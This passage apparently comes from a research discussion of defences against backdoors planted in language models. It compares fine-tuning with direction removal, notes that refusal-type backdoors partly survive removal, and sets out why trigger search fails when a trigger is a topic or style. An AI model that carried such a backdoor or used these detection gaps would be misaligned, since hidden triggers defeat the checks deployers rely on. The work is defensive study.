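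Fine-tuning probably did worse than Kim and colleagues' method because of the training examples. They fine-tuned the models on general instructions with the trigger added, but the backdoor appears only in coding tasks. Their method used coding prompts to find the direction for these backdoors, and it reduced attack success to 0%. Fine-tuning on coding examples might have closed much of the gap. A deployer who has discovered a trigger should therefore fine-tune on examples that combine it with every kind of task the model will perform.

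Direction removal was weakest against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests. Up to 15.5% of these attacks still succeeded, because the backdoor has so much in common with legitimate refusal that protecting legitimate refusal partly protects the backdoor too.

Finding the trigger may be the hardest part. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on each of their models and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had added it to the list. A deployer has no list known to contain the trigger, and a trigger that is a topic or a style would not be a single token. The method Kim and colleagues propose is therefore most useful after an incident has revealed the trigger.
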